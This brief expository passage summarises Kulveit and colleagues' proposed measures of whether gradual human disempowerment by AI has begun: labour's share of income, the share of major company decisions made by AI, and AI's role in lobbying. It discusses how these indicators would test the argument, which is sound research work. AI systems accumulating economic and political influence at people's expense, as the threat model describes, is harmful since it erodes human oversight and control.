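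Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could show whether the process has begun, including labour's share of income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in lobbying. Labour's share is the easiest to check. If it stayed near 60 percent after AI had taken over much of today's paid work, the first step of the argument would be wrong. A rapid fall would support that step, but researchers would still have to find out whether the people who lost income had also lost influence over policy.
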